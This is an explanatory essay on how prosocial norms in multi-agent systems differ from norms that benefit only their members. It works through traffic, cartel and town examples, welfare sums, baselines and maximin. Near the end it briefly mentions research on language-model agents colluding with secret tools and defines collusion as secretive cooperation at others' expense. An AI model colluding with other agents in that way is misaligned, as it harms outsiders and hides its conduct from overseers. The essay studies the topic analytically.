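# Prosocial norms in multi-agent systems, and how they differ from norms that benefit only their members

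## What is a norm among agents, and whom does it affect?

A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group should act, usually backed by approval or sanctions. People queue, return favours and keep promises partly because of norms. Computer scientists apply the idea to multi-agent systems, in which several agents act in a shared setting and affect one another. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, an organisation or a program. Researchers call a norm prosocial, roughly, when it leads agents to consider the welfare of others and tends to produce good outcomes for society as a whole. Other norms benefit the group that holds them but harm people outside it.

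A busy crossroads without traffic lights illustrates most of the ideas needed to tell prosocial norms from norms that benefit only their members. The drivers have to decide among themselves who goes first. Suppose they usually give way to the car on their right.

### Norms and mere regularities

A driver who gives way to the right is following a norm. She does it because she thinks other drivers do it too and would hold it against her if she didn't. Switching on the wipers in the rain is not a norm, even if every driver does it, because each would do the same on an empty road. In *Diagnosing Norms* (2016), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri uses the example of umbrellas and calls such a pattern a custom, which people follow because it meets their needs, whatever anyone else does.

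Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they hold two beliefs about their reference network, the people whose conduct and opinions matter to the choice. The first belief, an empirical expectation, is that most people in the network follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that most of them think one ought to follow it.

A pattern of behaviour that people would follow regardless of others is a custom, a shared moral rule or obedience to a legal injunction. If their choice does depend on others, Bicchieri calls the pattern a "descriptive norm" when seeing others follow it is enough, as with fashions and signalling systems, and a social norm when people also need to believe that others think they ought to follow it. From here on, "norm" without an adjective means a social norm.

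The test is hard to apply because expectations and behaviour also match in customs. Everyone in Philadelphia expects other residents to wear warm clothes in winter, and everyone wears them, but the cold explains both. Bicchieri therefore proposes changing people's expectations and observing whether their behaviour changes. An experimenter can tell one group of participants what people did in an earlier session, tell a control group nothing, and compare the two groups' choices. Where that is impractical, researchers can ask people what they would do if most others behaved differently, though she considers this less precise.

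Asking people whether they approve of a practice won't settle whether it is a norm either. Bicchieri reproduces survey figures showing that in Burkina Faso in 2006, 72.5% of women aged 15 to 49 had undergone female genital cutting and 11.1% supported it. A norm that most people privately dislike could produce this gap if each person thinks the others approve. So could coercion, or a practice so common that nobody considers an alternative. The surveys could not separate these explanations because they asked women about their attitudes, not their expectations.

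A norm can also exist where hardly anyone can be seen following it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of the Ik, whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied. Starving hunters went out alone so that they would not have to share what they caught. An observer would have seen little sharing, even though the hunters went out alone because of the sharing norm.

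### Sanctions, laws and hard limits

A sanction is a reward or penalty that others apply for following or breaking a norm. At the crossing, it might be a wave of thanks or a long blast on the horn. Sanctions are good evidence of a norm, but their absence doesn't rule one out. Some early theorists defined a norm by its sanctions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some norms carry none, and that people often conform when nobody could catch them.

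Breaking a norm can be hard to distinguish from punishing someone else for breaking it, particularly in simplified models. If two drivers can only "give way" or "go", a driver who goes out of turn may be breaking the norm or punishing the other driver for breaking it earlier.

Laws differ from norms in where they come from and how they persist. A legislature enacts and can amend a law, and officials enforce it, but nobody has a comparably simple way to change a norm on purpose. The same rule can be both a law and a norm, as giving way to traffic from the right is in many countries. Whether a driver is following the law or the norm depends on her reason for giving way. If she does so only because she fears a fine, she would do it whatever other drivers did, and the norm plays no part in her decision.

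Drivers can break laws and norms, but not a constraint hard-coded into the car. If the car's software has no command for entering an occupied crossing, the car isn't complying with a norm when it waits. *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) treats a norm among software agents as something a member can violate, with a moral or other sanction for doing so. A report that a group of programs "follows a norm" is therefore accurate only if the programs could have acted otherwise.

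### Obligation, prohibition and permission

A norm can require an action (an obligation), rule it out (a prohibition) or leave it open (a permission). Mashayekhi and colleagues write each norm as a condition paired with an operator applied to an action. The operator is `obl` for obligation, `prh` for prohibition or `may` for the neutral case. When two cars meet and one has the right of way, the norm for that car is `obl(Go)` and for the other `prh(Go)`. An agent whose norm is `may(Go)` can go or not go.

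Their system places the three operators on a continuous scale, with `may` in the middle, so a rule can start out neutral and become stricter over time.

### Designed and emergent norms

Engineers can design norms into a system by finding out what the people concerned require and translating those requirements into rules for the agents. For example, a fleet of self-driving cars might be programmed in advance to give way to the right. Norms can also emerge from repeated encounters between agents, without anyone laying them down.

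Mashayekhi and colleagues built a framework of the emergent kind, named Cha, and tried it on a simulated traffic intersection. In outline it works like this:

1. A car detects that it is about to conflict with another. If it has no rule for the situation, it creates one, starting from `may`.
2. It acts, sometimes at random and sometimes according to the rule. The random choices become rarer as the same situation recurs.
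3. It receives a payoff that depends on what both cars did, and updates two running scores, one for following the rule and one for violating it.
4. As one score pulls ahead, the operator hardens into `obl` or `prh`. At that point, in the authors' terms, a norm has emerged.
5. Cars pass their experience on to newcomers that have the same goals.

No central authority takes part. The paper presents this as an advantage because a central authority would be a single point of failure and could not guarantee the agents' autonomy.

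Among agents that are free to break a rule, it becomes a norm when they come to expect it of one another. A code of conduct that everyone ignores is therefore not yet a norm. A designer can supply the rule but not this expectation. One influential view holds that human norms resemble a grammar, in that they specify what is acceptable and nobody designed them. The claim that nobody designed them is probably too strong in general, since organisations often issue codes of conduct and some take hold.

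### Two problems at the crossing

To see why drivers would need a norm, suppose that traffic is heavy and the exits from the crossing are full. Each driver can wait until there is room, or enter and block the way. The table gives hypothetical delays in minutes, first for driver A and then for driver B, so lower numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B noses in |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 5, 1 |
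| **A noses in** | 1, 5 | 4, 4 |

If driver B holds back, driver A waits two minutes by holding back and one by nosing in. If B noses in, A waits five minutes by holding back and four by nosing in. Nosing in saves A a minute either way, and B can reason the same way, so two selfish drivers wait four minutes each when they could have waited two. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does than if no one does. The two-player version with this ordering of outcomes is the prisoner's dilemma.

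Choosing which side of the road to drive on is a different kind of problem, because each driver does best by keeping to the same side as everyone else. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, and a settled solution to it a convention. Conventions are largely self-enforcing. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right by government order on 3 September 1967. Bicchieri suggests the change went smoothly because nobody wanted to stay on the left once they expected everyone else to be on the right.

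A rule of holding back has no such built-in support, because drivers are always tempted to nose in. On Bicchieri's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a norm turns the dilemma into something closer to a coordination problem. To show this in the table, suppose that a driver who noses in against someone who held back suffers a sanction (or a bad conscience) that she dislikes as much as *s* extra minutes of waiting. Her delay in that case now counts as 1 + *s* minutes. If *s* is greater than 1, holding back is her best reply to a driver who holds back, but nosing in remains her best reply to a driver who noses in. The game then has two stable outcomes, one in which both hold back and one in which both nose in.

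Which of them the drivers reach depends on what they expect. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*. Her expected delay is 2*p* + 5(1 − *p*) if she holds back, and (1 + *s*)*p* + 4(1 − *p*) if she noses in. The first is smaller exactly when *p* × *s* > 1. With a sanction worth two minutes, she holds back only if she thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. This expresses the conditional preference in Bicchieri's definition as arithmetic, and it shows how a norm can collapse without anyone's values changing. If enough habitual queue-jumpers move into the neighbourhood, *p* drops below the threshold and drivers who used to hold back stop doing so.

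### Targets, beneficiaries and outsiders

In the table, nosing in always saves the driver who does it a minute and always delays the other three. That delay is an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the action or agreement. In *Externalities, Social Networks and the Emergence of Norms*, Opp (2018) gives the examples of firms that pollute a river and damage the local fishing industry, and of a new shopping centre that raises the value of the houses beside it.

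Agreements between willing parties can have externalities too. Bicchieri describes a man who pays the first person in a cinema queue to let him in ahead of her. Both are content, but everyone behind them has to wait for one more person. If he had been last in the queue and paid her to swap places, nobody else would have waited longer. Bicchieri observes that many people dislike the second deal as well, but don't usually feel entitled to stop it.

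In *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), the sociologist James Coleman traced the demand for norms to externalities and distinguished a norm's targets from its beneficiaries. The targets are the people whose actions the norm regulates, and the beneficiaries are those who gain when the targets comply. A norm is conjoint if the same people are both, and disjoint if they are different people. Holding back at the crossing is a conjoint norm because every driver has to do it and every driver benefits from the clear road. A norm against smoking next to non-smokers is disjoint, with smokers as its targets and the non-smokers near them as its beneficiaries. A norm against using the horn at night near the crossing would also be disjoint, since it would restrict drivers for the sake of people asleep nearby.

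A disjoint norm can unjustly burden one group for the benefit of another. One of Bicchieri's examples is the expectation among white people in the American South that black people should take menial jobs, which helped to sustain a system that favoured whites. Even a conjoint norm may distribute benefits and burdens unevenly. For example, if traffic is heavy on the road with the right of way, a driver on the other road can wait for a very long time.

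Targets and beneficiaries are both members in the sense that the norm applies to them. It requires something of targets and gives beneficiaries a claim on the targets' conduct. An agent can be a member in this sense without having consented to it or being better off overall.

Suppose the drivers settle into a pattern in which a whole line of cars goes through from one road, then a whole line from the other, with no gap between. Every driver saves time, but a pedestrian waiting on the kerb can no longer get across. She is not a target of the norm, because it regulates the drivers' conduct, and she is not a beneficiary. She also has no row or column in the drivers' table. Neither of Coleman's terms covers her, even though the norm leaves her worse off. She is an outsider, someone whom a norm affects but who is not a member of the group that holds it.

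Outsiders can gain from a norm as well as lose. If the drivers' norm had slowed traffic and opened gaps in it, the pedestrian would have benefited without anyone intending it. Often, though, a norm protects only the group that holds it. Bicchieri reports that favela dwellers in Brazil punish stealing within their group but not outside it. Outsiders may well want a norm of their own in response, but Opp stresses that in Coleman's theory externalities only create a demand for norms and do not guarantee that one will appear.

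Software agents can leave a pedestrian waiting at the kerb in the same way. When a car learns from payoffs determined by its own move and the other car's, the pedestrian's wait affects what it learns only if a designer has included that wait in the payoffs.

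## What makes a norm prosocial?

"Prosocial" has several meanings, so two people could agree on every fact about the drivers and the pedestrian on the kerb and still disagree about whether the drivers' norm is prosocial. On an outcome definition, a norm is prosocial if society is better off with it than without it. On a guidance definition, a norm is prosocial if its content requires those who follow it to take other people's welfare into account. "Let someone through if they have waited much longer than you" meets this condition, unlike "give way to the right". On a motive definition, a norm is prosocial if people comply because they care about those it helps.

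### What "often" leaves open

Mashayekhi and colleagues write that prosocial norms "help achieve positive outcomes for society" and "often" guide agents to consider the welfare of others. Because "often" applies only to the guidance, the definition taken literally requires a good outcome and treats the guidance as typical. It would include a norm that benefits society without anyone considering others, and exclude a considerate norm with bad results. On a looser reading, both parts describe typical prosocial norms and neither is necessary, but then the definition can't settle whether a disputed norm is prosocial.

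The design of their simulated cars may explain the hedge. The norms the cars learn only determine who goes first. Consideration for others comes from a separate part of each car's decision-making, which can make it give up its right of way to a car that has waited much longer. It then departs from the norm that favours it. A system can therefore contain considerate agents even though none of its norms concern anyone's welfare.

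"Positive outcomes for society" also needs to be defined. Mashayekhi and colleagues use two standards, the total gain across the system and maximin, which judges an arrangement by how its worst-off party fares. They acknowledge that the two can conflict. A right-of-way rule that shortens the average wait but leaves a few cars stuck for a long time may do well on the total and badly on maximin.

They apply both standards to the members of the system. They mention outsiders only in their topics for future work, where they ask whether a group's actions would satisfy ethical criteria with respect to outsiders as well as members.

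### Definitions of prosocial behaviour

The word "prosocial" comes from research on behaviour, where its meaning is no more settled than it is for norms. For *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2022) searched four psychology journals for articles on either subject published between January 2010 and May 2021. Only 70 of the 273 articles they found included a relevant definition.

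Some definitions of prosocial behaviour emphasise the actor's intentions, while others emphasise the consequences or society's approval. Someone who prays in private for a friend's recovery acts prosocially if a good intention is enough, but not if the friend has to benefit. An employee who flatters her boss to get a promotion acts prosocially by either standard, because she intends to make the boss feel good and succeeds.

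The flatterer intends to please her boss, but her motive is to get a promotion. Psychologists who define prosocial behaviour by intention generally count acts with such mixed or selfish motives as prosocial, and keep the word "altruism" for acts whose ultimate goal is another's welfare. Defining a prosocial norm by motive is therefore closer to their definition of altruism than to their definition of prosocial behaviour.

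Sociologists mostly define prosociality and related terms by consequences rather than motives. Barrera (2026), in *Altruism, Prosociality, and Cooperation in Experimental Social Dilemmas*, writes that they do so because they are trying to explain, among other things, whether altruistic motives exist and what triggers them. A definition that required an altruistic motive would assume part of the answer.

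Researchers who compare children with other primates disagree about whether failed help counts as prosocial. In *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2024) set three conditions: the act must benefit someone other than the actor, the actor must intend this result, and she must be free to act otherwise. An ape that accidentally drops fruit which another picks up doesn't qualify, and neither does one that tries to help and fails. Kopp and colleagues exclude failures on practical grounds, because an observer can see a benefit but has to guess what an unsuccessful infant or ape was trying to do.

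Li, Déniz and colleagues (2025), in *Prosociality is centred on intentions, not outcomes*, reply that benefits, like intentions, are hard to identify. A parent who straps a protesting child into a car seat is helping, though the child would deny it. Food that looks like a generous gift may be contaminated. They add that researchers who exclude accidental benefits already judge intentions, and could judge the intentions behind failed attempts to help in the same way.

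This last argument seems right for the study of minds, since a clumsy attempt to help is evidence about how helping develops, much as babbling is evidence about how language develops. But Li and colleagues accept that questions about evolution have to be answered by looking at actual outcomes, because natural selection acts on outcomes rather than intentions. Norms resemble the evolutionary case in that people have to live with a norm's effects whatever its followers intended.

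The nearest thing a norm has to an intention is its content, meaning what it requires people to do and for whose sake. A guidance definition of norms is therefore roughly analogous to an intention definition of acts.

### Does prosocial behaviour have to be costly?

Computer scientists often require a prosocial act to be costly to the agent, a condition that many psychologists leave out. Paiva, Santos and Santos (2018), in *Engineering Pro-Sociality with Autonomous Agents*, describe pro-social behaviour as costly actions that benefit others, such as donating blood or giving up one's seat on a bus. Mashayekhi and colleagues, who cite them, are less consistent. They first define a prosocial act as one that benefits others "even if suboptimal to itself", which allows for a cost without requiring one. Later in the same paper, they describe the act as unfavourable to the agent, which does require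 a cost.

These researchers emphasize individual cost because selfish agents would help anyway if helping benefited them, and nobody would need to explain or engineer the behavior. Paiva and colleagues note that costly cooperation challenges both evolutionary and economic theory. *Prosocial dynamics in multiagent systems* (2024) states that prosocial actions give rise to a social dilemma when they are "socially desirable yet individually costly".

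Other definitions usually do not require the actor to sacrifice anything. In *Cognitive aspects of prosocial behavior in nonhuman primates*, Cronin (2012) counts any behaviour that benefits another individual as prosocial, and treats sacrifice as what distinguishes altruism. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) say that prosocial behaviour "often" involves personal sacrifice. Kopp and colleagues include an orangutan mother who bridges a gap between two trees so that her infant can cross, though she sacrifices almost nothing. Kleber, Hartl and colleagues (2024), who studied which acts people saw as prosocial during the pandemic, set a condition between requiring a sacrifice and not requiring one. They describe prosocial behaviours as those that benefit others more than oneself, so the actor may gain as long as others gain more.

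"Cost" also has more than one meaning. As Pfattheicher and colleagues explain, economists usually mean the money, and sometimes the time or energy, that the actor gives up in a particular situation. Evolutionary biologists call an act costly only if repeating it over a lifetime reduces the number of the actor's offspring who survive to adulthood.

An agent can lose by complying with a norm once and still gain from living under it. At the crossing, a driver loses a minute each time she holds back, but the norm as a whole saves her two. This makes sense of the claim in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) that prosocial behaviour may be sub-optimal for an actor and yet lead to "win-win" outcomes for the system.

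Some norms require a sacrifice each time and also leave the follower worse off overall. A driver who follows a norm against honking at night gives something up each time, and if she lives far from the crossing, she gets none of the quiet in return. If prosocial norms had to leave their followers worse off overall, this norm would qualify, but holding back at the crossing would not. That would be an odd result for researchers who came to prosociality through social dilemmas. The condition that the follower must give something up works better as a description of individual acts.

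### Prosocial as socially desirable

Ajmeri and colleagues say in passing that "prosocial" means "socially desirable". Pfattheicher and colleagues trace this idea in psychology to a 1984 definition by John Dovidio, which counts behaviour as prosocial if the individual's society values it. They point out that this definition doesn't require anyone's welfare to improve, so it could include militant action that harms another group.

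Approval also changes with circumstances. Kleber and colleagues observe that some behaviour once considered prosocial, such as holding social gatherings, became forbidden or antisocial during the pandemic. An outcome definition can explain the change, since gatherings had begun to spread a disease. Under an approval definition, gatherings stopped being prosocial because people's opinion of them changed.

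Defining "prosocial" as "socially desirable" has a more basic problem when applied to norms. A social norm in Bicchieri's sense already involves a belief that others approve of it. If that belief is accurate and "society" means those others, every social norm is socially desirable, so calling a norm "prosocial" doesn't distinguish it from any other social norm.

The norms in *NormGym* (2026), a simulated grid world, have no built-in connection to welfare. A newcomer joins a community and must infer a hidden norm from how others behave and what they punish. *NormGym* defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions, and the content is arbitrary by design. For example, one family of norms restricts which locations an agent may enter. The community can enforce such a rule even if it benefits nobody.

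The gloss would be informative again if it also counted outsiders' approval, but one would then have to say whose approval counts and how much. Ajmeri and colleagues mention a lung patient whose coworkers don't wear masks as an example of someone in a minority whose values differ from society's. What is socially desirable in that workplace may be bad for the patient. The gloss is probably best read as shorthand, since Ajmeri and colleagues also expect prosocial behaviour to benefit the system.

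### Four test cases

The table applies the definitions to four norms. The entries depend on some assumptions, which the discussion below sets out.

| Norm | Outcome | Guidance | Motive | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on the right | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Keeping to a cartel's price | No, if buyers count | Towards fellow sellers only | Towards fellow sellers only | Among the sellers |
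| Waving pedestrians across, which leads to accidents | No | Yes | Yes | Until people learn of the accidents |
| Stopping to help at breakdowns, for fear of being shunned | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

When everyone drives on the right, there are fewer head-on collisions. A driver who cares only about her own safety will keep to the right as reliably as one who also cares about others. Mashayekhi and colleagues found something similar in simulated cars. When traffic was equal in both directions, the north–south cars learned to go first in 508 of 1,000 runs, and the east–west cars did in the other 492. Either rule avoided collisions, and the cars learned it from their own payoffs, without any concern for others.

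*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) distinguishes conventions from social norms by the absence of expected sanctions. Driving on the right is strictly a convention, but it also resembles a social norm because drivers disapprove of people who drive on the wrong side.

If the guidance definition covered this case because the rule directs drivers to do something that in fact protects others, it would cover every useful rule. It would then pick out the same norms as the outcome definition, and there would be no reason to have both.

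Suppose several sellers form a cartel and agree to keep their prices high. Each could win customers from the rest by charging a little less, so a seller who keeps to the agreement gives up sales for the others' sake. Suppose one seller does this because she knows the other sellers' families and sincerely doesn't want to ruin them. Meanwhile, buyers pay more, some go without, and together they lose more than the sellers gain.

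Her loyalty satisfies the cost condition and fits Barrera's description of cooperation as putting collective goals ahead of narrow self-interest. It also meets all three of Kopp and colleagues' conditions, because she intentionally and freely benefits someone other than herself. Those conditions can be met even if others suffer. Kopp and colleagues say their definition includes third parties who punish others to enforce behaviour that benefits the group, so a seller who punished a discounter on behalf of the rest would seem to qualify.

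This wording is reasonable for classifying single acts, since one act can help one person and hurt another. It causes problems when applied to norms, because a norm "benefits another" if even one person gains, while whether it is "good for society" depends on how everyone fares. Requiring genuine concern wouldn't exclude the cartel either, because the seller's genuine concern extends only to other sellers.

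The drivers at the crossing might feel sorry for the pedestrian and make it a norm to stop and wave people across. But if the road has two lanes in each direction, drivers in the next lane can't see someone stepping out from behind a stopped car. If more pedestrians are injured as a result, the norm was never prosocial on an outcome definition. Li and colleagues would still count each driver's gesture as prosocial, as they do the gift of food that turns out to be contaminated.

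Their question about when to assess a benefit applies here too. The new norm might look successful for a month, until the first accident. A definition based on outcomes therefore needs a set period for counting results, and whoever applies it may have to revise their judgment later.

The well-meant norm and the cartel both harm people, but their followers are likely to respond differently when they learn of the harm. Drivers who wave people across for the pedestrians' sake have a reason to stop once they see the accident figures, while the loyal seller has no such reason when she sees what buyers are paying, unless she starts to care about them. If we classify norms only by their outcomes, we put both in the same category and lose this difference.

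Suppose drivers in a remote district are expected to stop for anyone whose car has broken down, and one driver stops only because her neighbours would otherwise shun her. The norm requires her to attend to someone else's need, and the stranded motorist gets home. She intends to get him moving again, even though her motive is to avoid being shunned, so she acts prosocially if intention is the test. She isn't altruistic, at least by a definition that Pfattheicher and colleagues quote from Eisenberg and Miller, which excludes acts done to avoid punishment.

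Kopp and colleagues require that the actor was not "noticeably" forced and could have acted otherwise, so whether help is voluntary depends on how much pressure the helper is under. A driver who risks only a few cold looks for not stopping to help can still drive on. If her neighbours threatened to burn down her house, it would be much harder to call her help voluntary. Kopp and colleagues don't say exactly how much pressure is too much.

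A definition based on motive excludes a driver who stops for stranded motorists only to avoid a penalty, whatever the penalty's size. But if every driver in the district would stop out of pure concern even if nobody else did, their practice would be a shared moral rule in Bicchieri's terms, not a social norm. The strictest motive definition would therefore leave hardly any prosocial norms. A milder version could accept people who care about stranded motorists but also need to know that others are doing their share. It would have to specify how much of the compliance should come from caring.

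Motives are also difficult to measure. Ajmeri and colleagues say that researchers lack a metric that distinguishes high compliance due to internalised norms from high compliance due to fear of sanctions. Experimenters can learn something about motives by varying the incentives. Li and colleagues cite a review that found young children's helping did not increase when it earned them material or reputational rewards, which suggests concern for the recipient. They also cite evidence that children act more prosocially when others are watching, so children seem to want to look good too.

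Mashayekhi and colleagues give their cars a quantity called guilt, but they use the word as a convenient metaphor and don't claim psychological realism. A programmer can check whether a car's calculations include another car's delay. That shows how the car chooses, which is enough for most engineering purposes, but it doesn't establish that the car cares about anyone.

### Prosocial towards whom?

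Under each of these definitions, whether the cartel's norm is prosocial depends on whether buyers count, and none of the definitions settles that. The norm has good outcomes for sellers and bad ones for buyers. It directs concern to sellers only and expresses concern for sellers only, and sellers approve of it. The term "prosocial" therefore means little until one specifies who counts.

Researchers differ on who must benefit for behaviour to count as prosocial. Pfattheicher and colleagues found that the recipients range from one individual to groups or society at large, and that some definitions include animals. *Untying the Text*, a review of work on prosociality and kindness in organisations, lists a person, a group, an organisation, a community or a higher social goal as possible beneficiaries. Under definitions this broad, both loyalty to a cartel and donating blood to strangers can count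 as prosocial.

Paiva and colleagues want pro-social computing to support actions that benefit "the society and others", and they warn of competition from tools that serve only a few people, such as bots that spread misinformation. Such bots might greatly help the people who run them, so the contrast only makes sense if "others" includes more than those people.

Anyone who calls a norm prosocial should therefore specify the set of others they mean. The cartel's norm is prosocial towards the sellers but antisocial towards the buyers. If no set is specified, the sensible default is everyone the norm affects, including outsiders, because "member-benefiting" already describes a norm that is good for its own group. How far the set should extend, for instance to animals, is an ethical question that a definition can't answer. If two people state their sets, they can find out whether they disagree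 about the facts or about who matters.

Once the set is clear, the definitions suit different purposes. Someone deciding whether to keep, change or abolish a norm needs an outcome definition and a way to compare gains and losses. The guidance definition is more useful to someone designing a norm, because she can apply it before there are any results. It may also help in situations nobody planned for. If a child runs into the road, the rule "keep right" doesn't help a driver decide what to do, but a driver who follows a norm of looking out for others will at least look for a way to avoid the child.

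Defining a prosocial norm by people's motives for following it helps predict whether they will still follow it when the sanctions disappear. The driver who fears her neighbours may not stop for a stranded motorist on an empty road at night, while one who cares about stranded motorists probably will. Approval also helps predict behaviour, since people are more likely to uphold a norm they think others endorse, but it is a poor guide to whether the norm benefits anyone.

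The combined definition from Mashayekhi and colleagues would be stricter without the word "often". A norm would then be prosocial only if it guided agents to consider everyone affected and produced good outcomes for them. Stopping at breakdowns would qualify, even if some people helped reluctantly. The cartel's price and the wave across the road would not. Driving on the right would also fail, as would most other useful conventions that people follow without thinking of anyone else.

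## How can benefit to members be told apart from benefit to society?

Anyone who judges a norm by its outcomes has to compare what different people gain and lose. The comparison needs a baseline, which is usually the situation that would hold without the norm. For each person the norm affects, take her welfare under the norm and subtract her welfare under the baseline. Let *M* be the sum of these differences for members and *O* the sum for outsiders. On a simple sum, the norm's effect on society is

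*S* = *M* + *O*

A norm is member-benefiting if *M* is greater than zero, whatever the value of *O*. By this measure, it harms society if outsiders lose more than members gain. A norm can also benefit both its members and society.

### Five norms in an invented town

Suppose the workshop owners in a small town hold five norms. The owners are the members, and the outsiders are their customers, their neighbours and the people who live downstream. The figures are invented, in hundreds of pounds a month, and each norm is measured against the same town without it.

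| Norm | Members (*M*) | Outsiders (*O*) | Society (*S*) | Which side loses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning borrowed tools | +8 | 0 | +8 | Neither |
| Never undercutting a colleague's price | +8 | −12 | −4 | Outsiders |
| Treating waste before discharging it | −3 | +10 | +7 | Members |
| Avenging every insult | −5 | −5 | −10 | Both |
| Staying late to help a colleague finish an order | +8 | −5 | +3 | Outsiders |

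The tool norm and the price norm look the same in the members' column, since each is worth 8 to the owners. But customers lose 12 under the price norm. The owners gain 8 of that, and the other 4 is lost because some jobs that customers would have bought at a lower price are no longer done.

The norm of treating waste does not benefit the group's members, but it adds almost as much to society as the norm of returning tools. The norm of avenging insults hurts everyone. Groups can hold norms that do them no good, for example because each owner expects the others to despise her if she lets an insult pass.

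Staying late to help a colleague is kind, but the machines keep the neighbours awake. The norm passes if we add up everyone's gains and losses, but it fails a no-harm rule, under which no norm may leave anyone worse off than the baseline. The price norm and the feuding also fail this rule, as does waste treatment, because the owners lose 3.

Compensation could change some of these results. If the owners paid the neighbours 6, the owners would still be 2 ahead and the neighbours would be 1 ahead. People downstream could likewise pay the owners 4 to treat their waste. Compensation wouldn't work for the price norm, because the owners would have to pay 12 and have gained only 8. Economists call a change a Kaldor–Hicks improvement if the winners could compensate the losers. A norm can qualify even if nobody pays, in which case the neighbours are still worse off.

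### Losers among the members

A norm can have a positive total for its members and still harm some of them. Suppose there are ten owners. Eight have been in business for years and gain 2 each from the price norm. The other two have just opened, and low prices were their only way to attract customers, so they lose 4 each. The total is 16 − 8 = 8, as in the table, although the norm harms a fifth of the members.

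It isn't always clear whether the people harmed by a norm are members of the group. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a cartel between the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo, which the European Commission fined a combined 329 million euros in 2025. Among other things, the companies had agreed not to poach each other's employees. An employee who never received a better offer is a harmed member if the group is everyone who works for the two companies, but a harmed outsider if the group is only their managers. Counting her as an outsider instead of a member changes *M* and *O* but not *S*, while leaving her out of both changes *S*.

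### The choice of baseline

Treating their waste leaves the owners 3 worse off only compared with dumping it. If the baseline is a clean river, treating the waste changes nobody's payoff, while dumping it gains the owners 3 and loses the people downstream 10.

On either baseline, treating waste scores 7 more than dumping it. Changing the baseline never changes how a simple sum ranks norms, provided they all share the same one, because the same amount is subtracted from each total. What the no-harm rule forbids, however, can change with the baseline. If the baseline is the dirty river, the rule forbids a norm of treating waste because it leaves the owners worse off, and if the baseline is the clean river, it forbids dumping because that leaves the residents worse off. Choosing between the two baselines is partly a moral decision about whether the owners have a right to dump or the residents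 have a right to clean water.

Researchers who study software agents have compared outcomes with several baselines. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, use the competitive outcome, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, where each agent's action is its best reply to the others' actions. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of language-model agents, uses the best result the agents could have achieved together on an objective their designer has set.

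If the baseline is the best possible result, no norm can score above zero, and even one that greatly improves on what came before counts as a loss if a better norm was available. This baseline suits an engineer who built the agents to maximise something. Someone deciding whether to abolish a norm needs to know what would probably replace it, which may not be free competition. For example, owners who gave up their price norm might divide the town into territories instead.

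### Who counts as society

Suppose the owners say they can afford to treat their waste only if they stop undercutting each other, and they adopt both norms together. The owners gain 8 − 3 = 5, customers lose 12, and people downstream gain 10. If "society" means only the buyers and sellers, it loses 7, but if it also includes the people downstream, it gains 3.

Competition authorities face a similar problem when firms ask to cooperate for the sake of the environment. *Green antitrust conundrum* (2024) models a regulator who decides whether to allow collusion with a social goal, and an inspector who may investigate if the price is high. If the inspector commits to investigating every high price, the firms never break their terms, so the regulator can allow collusion in more cases than if the inspector had discretion. The commitment is costly, but without it firms might break their terms. In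 the invented town, owners who raised their prices and kept dumping would bring back the price norm's loss of 4.

Society also includes future generations. A whaling fleet's norms might benefit every living whaler but leave few whales for the next generation.

### How to measure welfare

Adding up pounds assumes that a pound matters equally to everyone. If the owners are poor and the customers rich, one might give an owner's pound more weight than a customer's. If it gets more than 1.5 times the weight, the price norm's gains outweigh its losses, since the two are equal at 1.5 (8 × 1.5 = 12).

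Some losses do not appear in the prices people pay. Idowu and colleagues describe how France's three mobile operators coordinated to keep low-cost plans off the market until a fourth company entered in 2012. A study that tracked only the prices of existing plans would have missed the loss to people who wanted a cheaper one.

The timing of gains and losses also matters. Sivachandran and Paleja discount the future, counting each period δ times as much as the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1. They apply the same δ to the players and the third party. Suppose a norm gives its members 8 today and costs outsiders 12 in ten years. With a δ of 0.95 a year, the later loss counts for only about 7.2 today, which is less than the members' gain, so the norm passes.

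When the agents are software, the figures used to measure benefit may not represent welfare at all. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), for example, uses game scores. These are easy to compare, but a program's score matters to society only through its effects on someone whose welfare counts.

### How to combine gains and losses

The simple sum and the no-harm rule are both calculated from changes in welfare. Maximin depends on the worst-off party's final level of welfare, so applying it also requires knowing each side's starting level, which the table doesn't show.

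Suppose each side counts as a single party, with the owners starting at 10 and the neighbours at 20. If the owners stay late to help each other, they rise to 18 and the neighbours drop to 15. The lowest figure rises from 10 to 15, so the norm passes. If the neighbours had started at 10 and the owners at 20, the same loss would have left the neighbours at 5, and the norm would have failed.

Maximin can even favour the price norm. If the owners start at 10 and the customers at 25, and the norm leaves them at 18 and 13, the worst-off party has 13 instead of 10, but the total falls by 4. Someone whose first concern is poverty may accept this. But maximin would still favour the norm if customers fell to 11, even though they would lose 14 and the minimum would rise by only 1.

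Mashayekhi and colleagues expect prosocial agents to ease the conflict between high total benefit and fairness to individuals, because worse-off agents in their system are more likely to benefit from others' prosocial acts. That may make such conflicts less common, but someone still has to choose a rule for those that remain.

### Formal definitions of collusion

Collusion is joint action that benefits some agents at the expense of others, so anyone who tries to define it formally faces all these choices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that the term has no universal definition, though it generally refers to secretive cooperation at someone else's expense.

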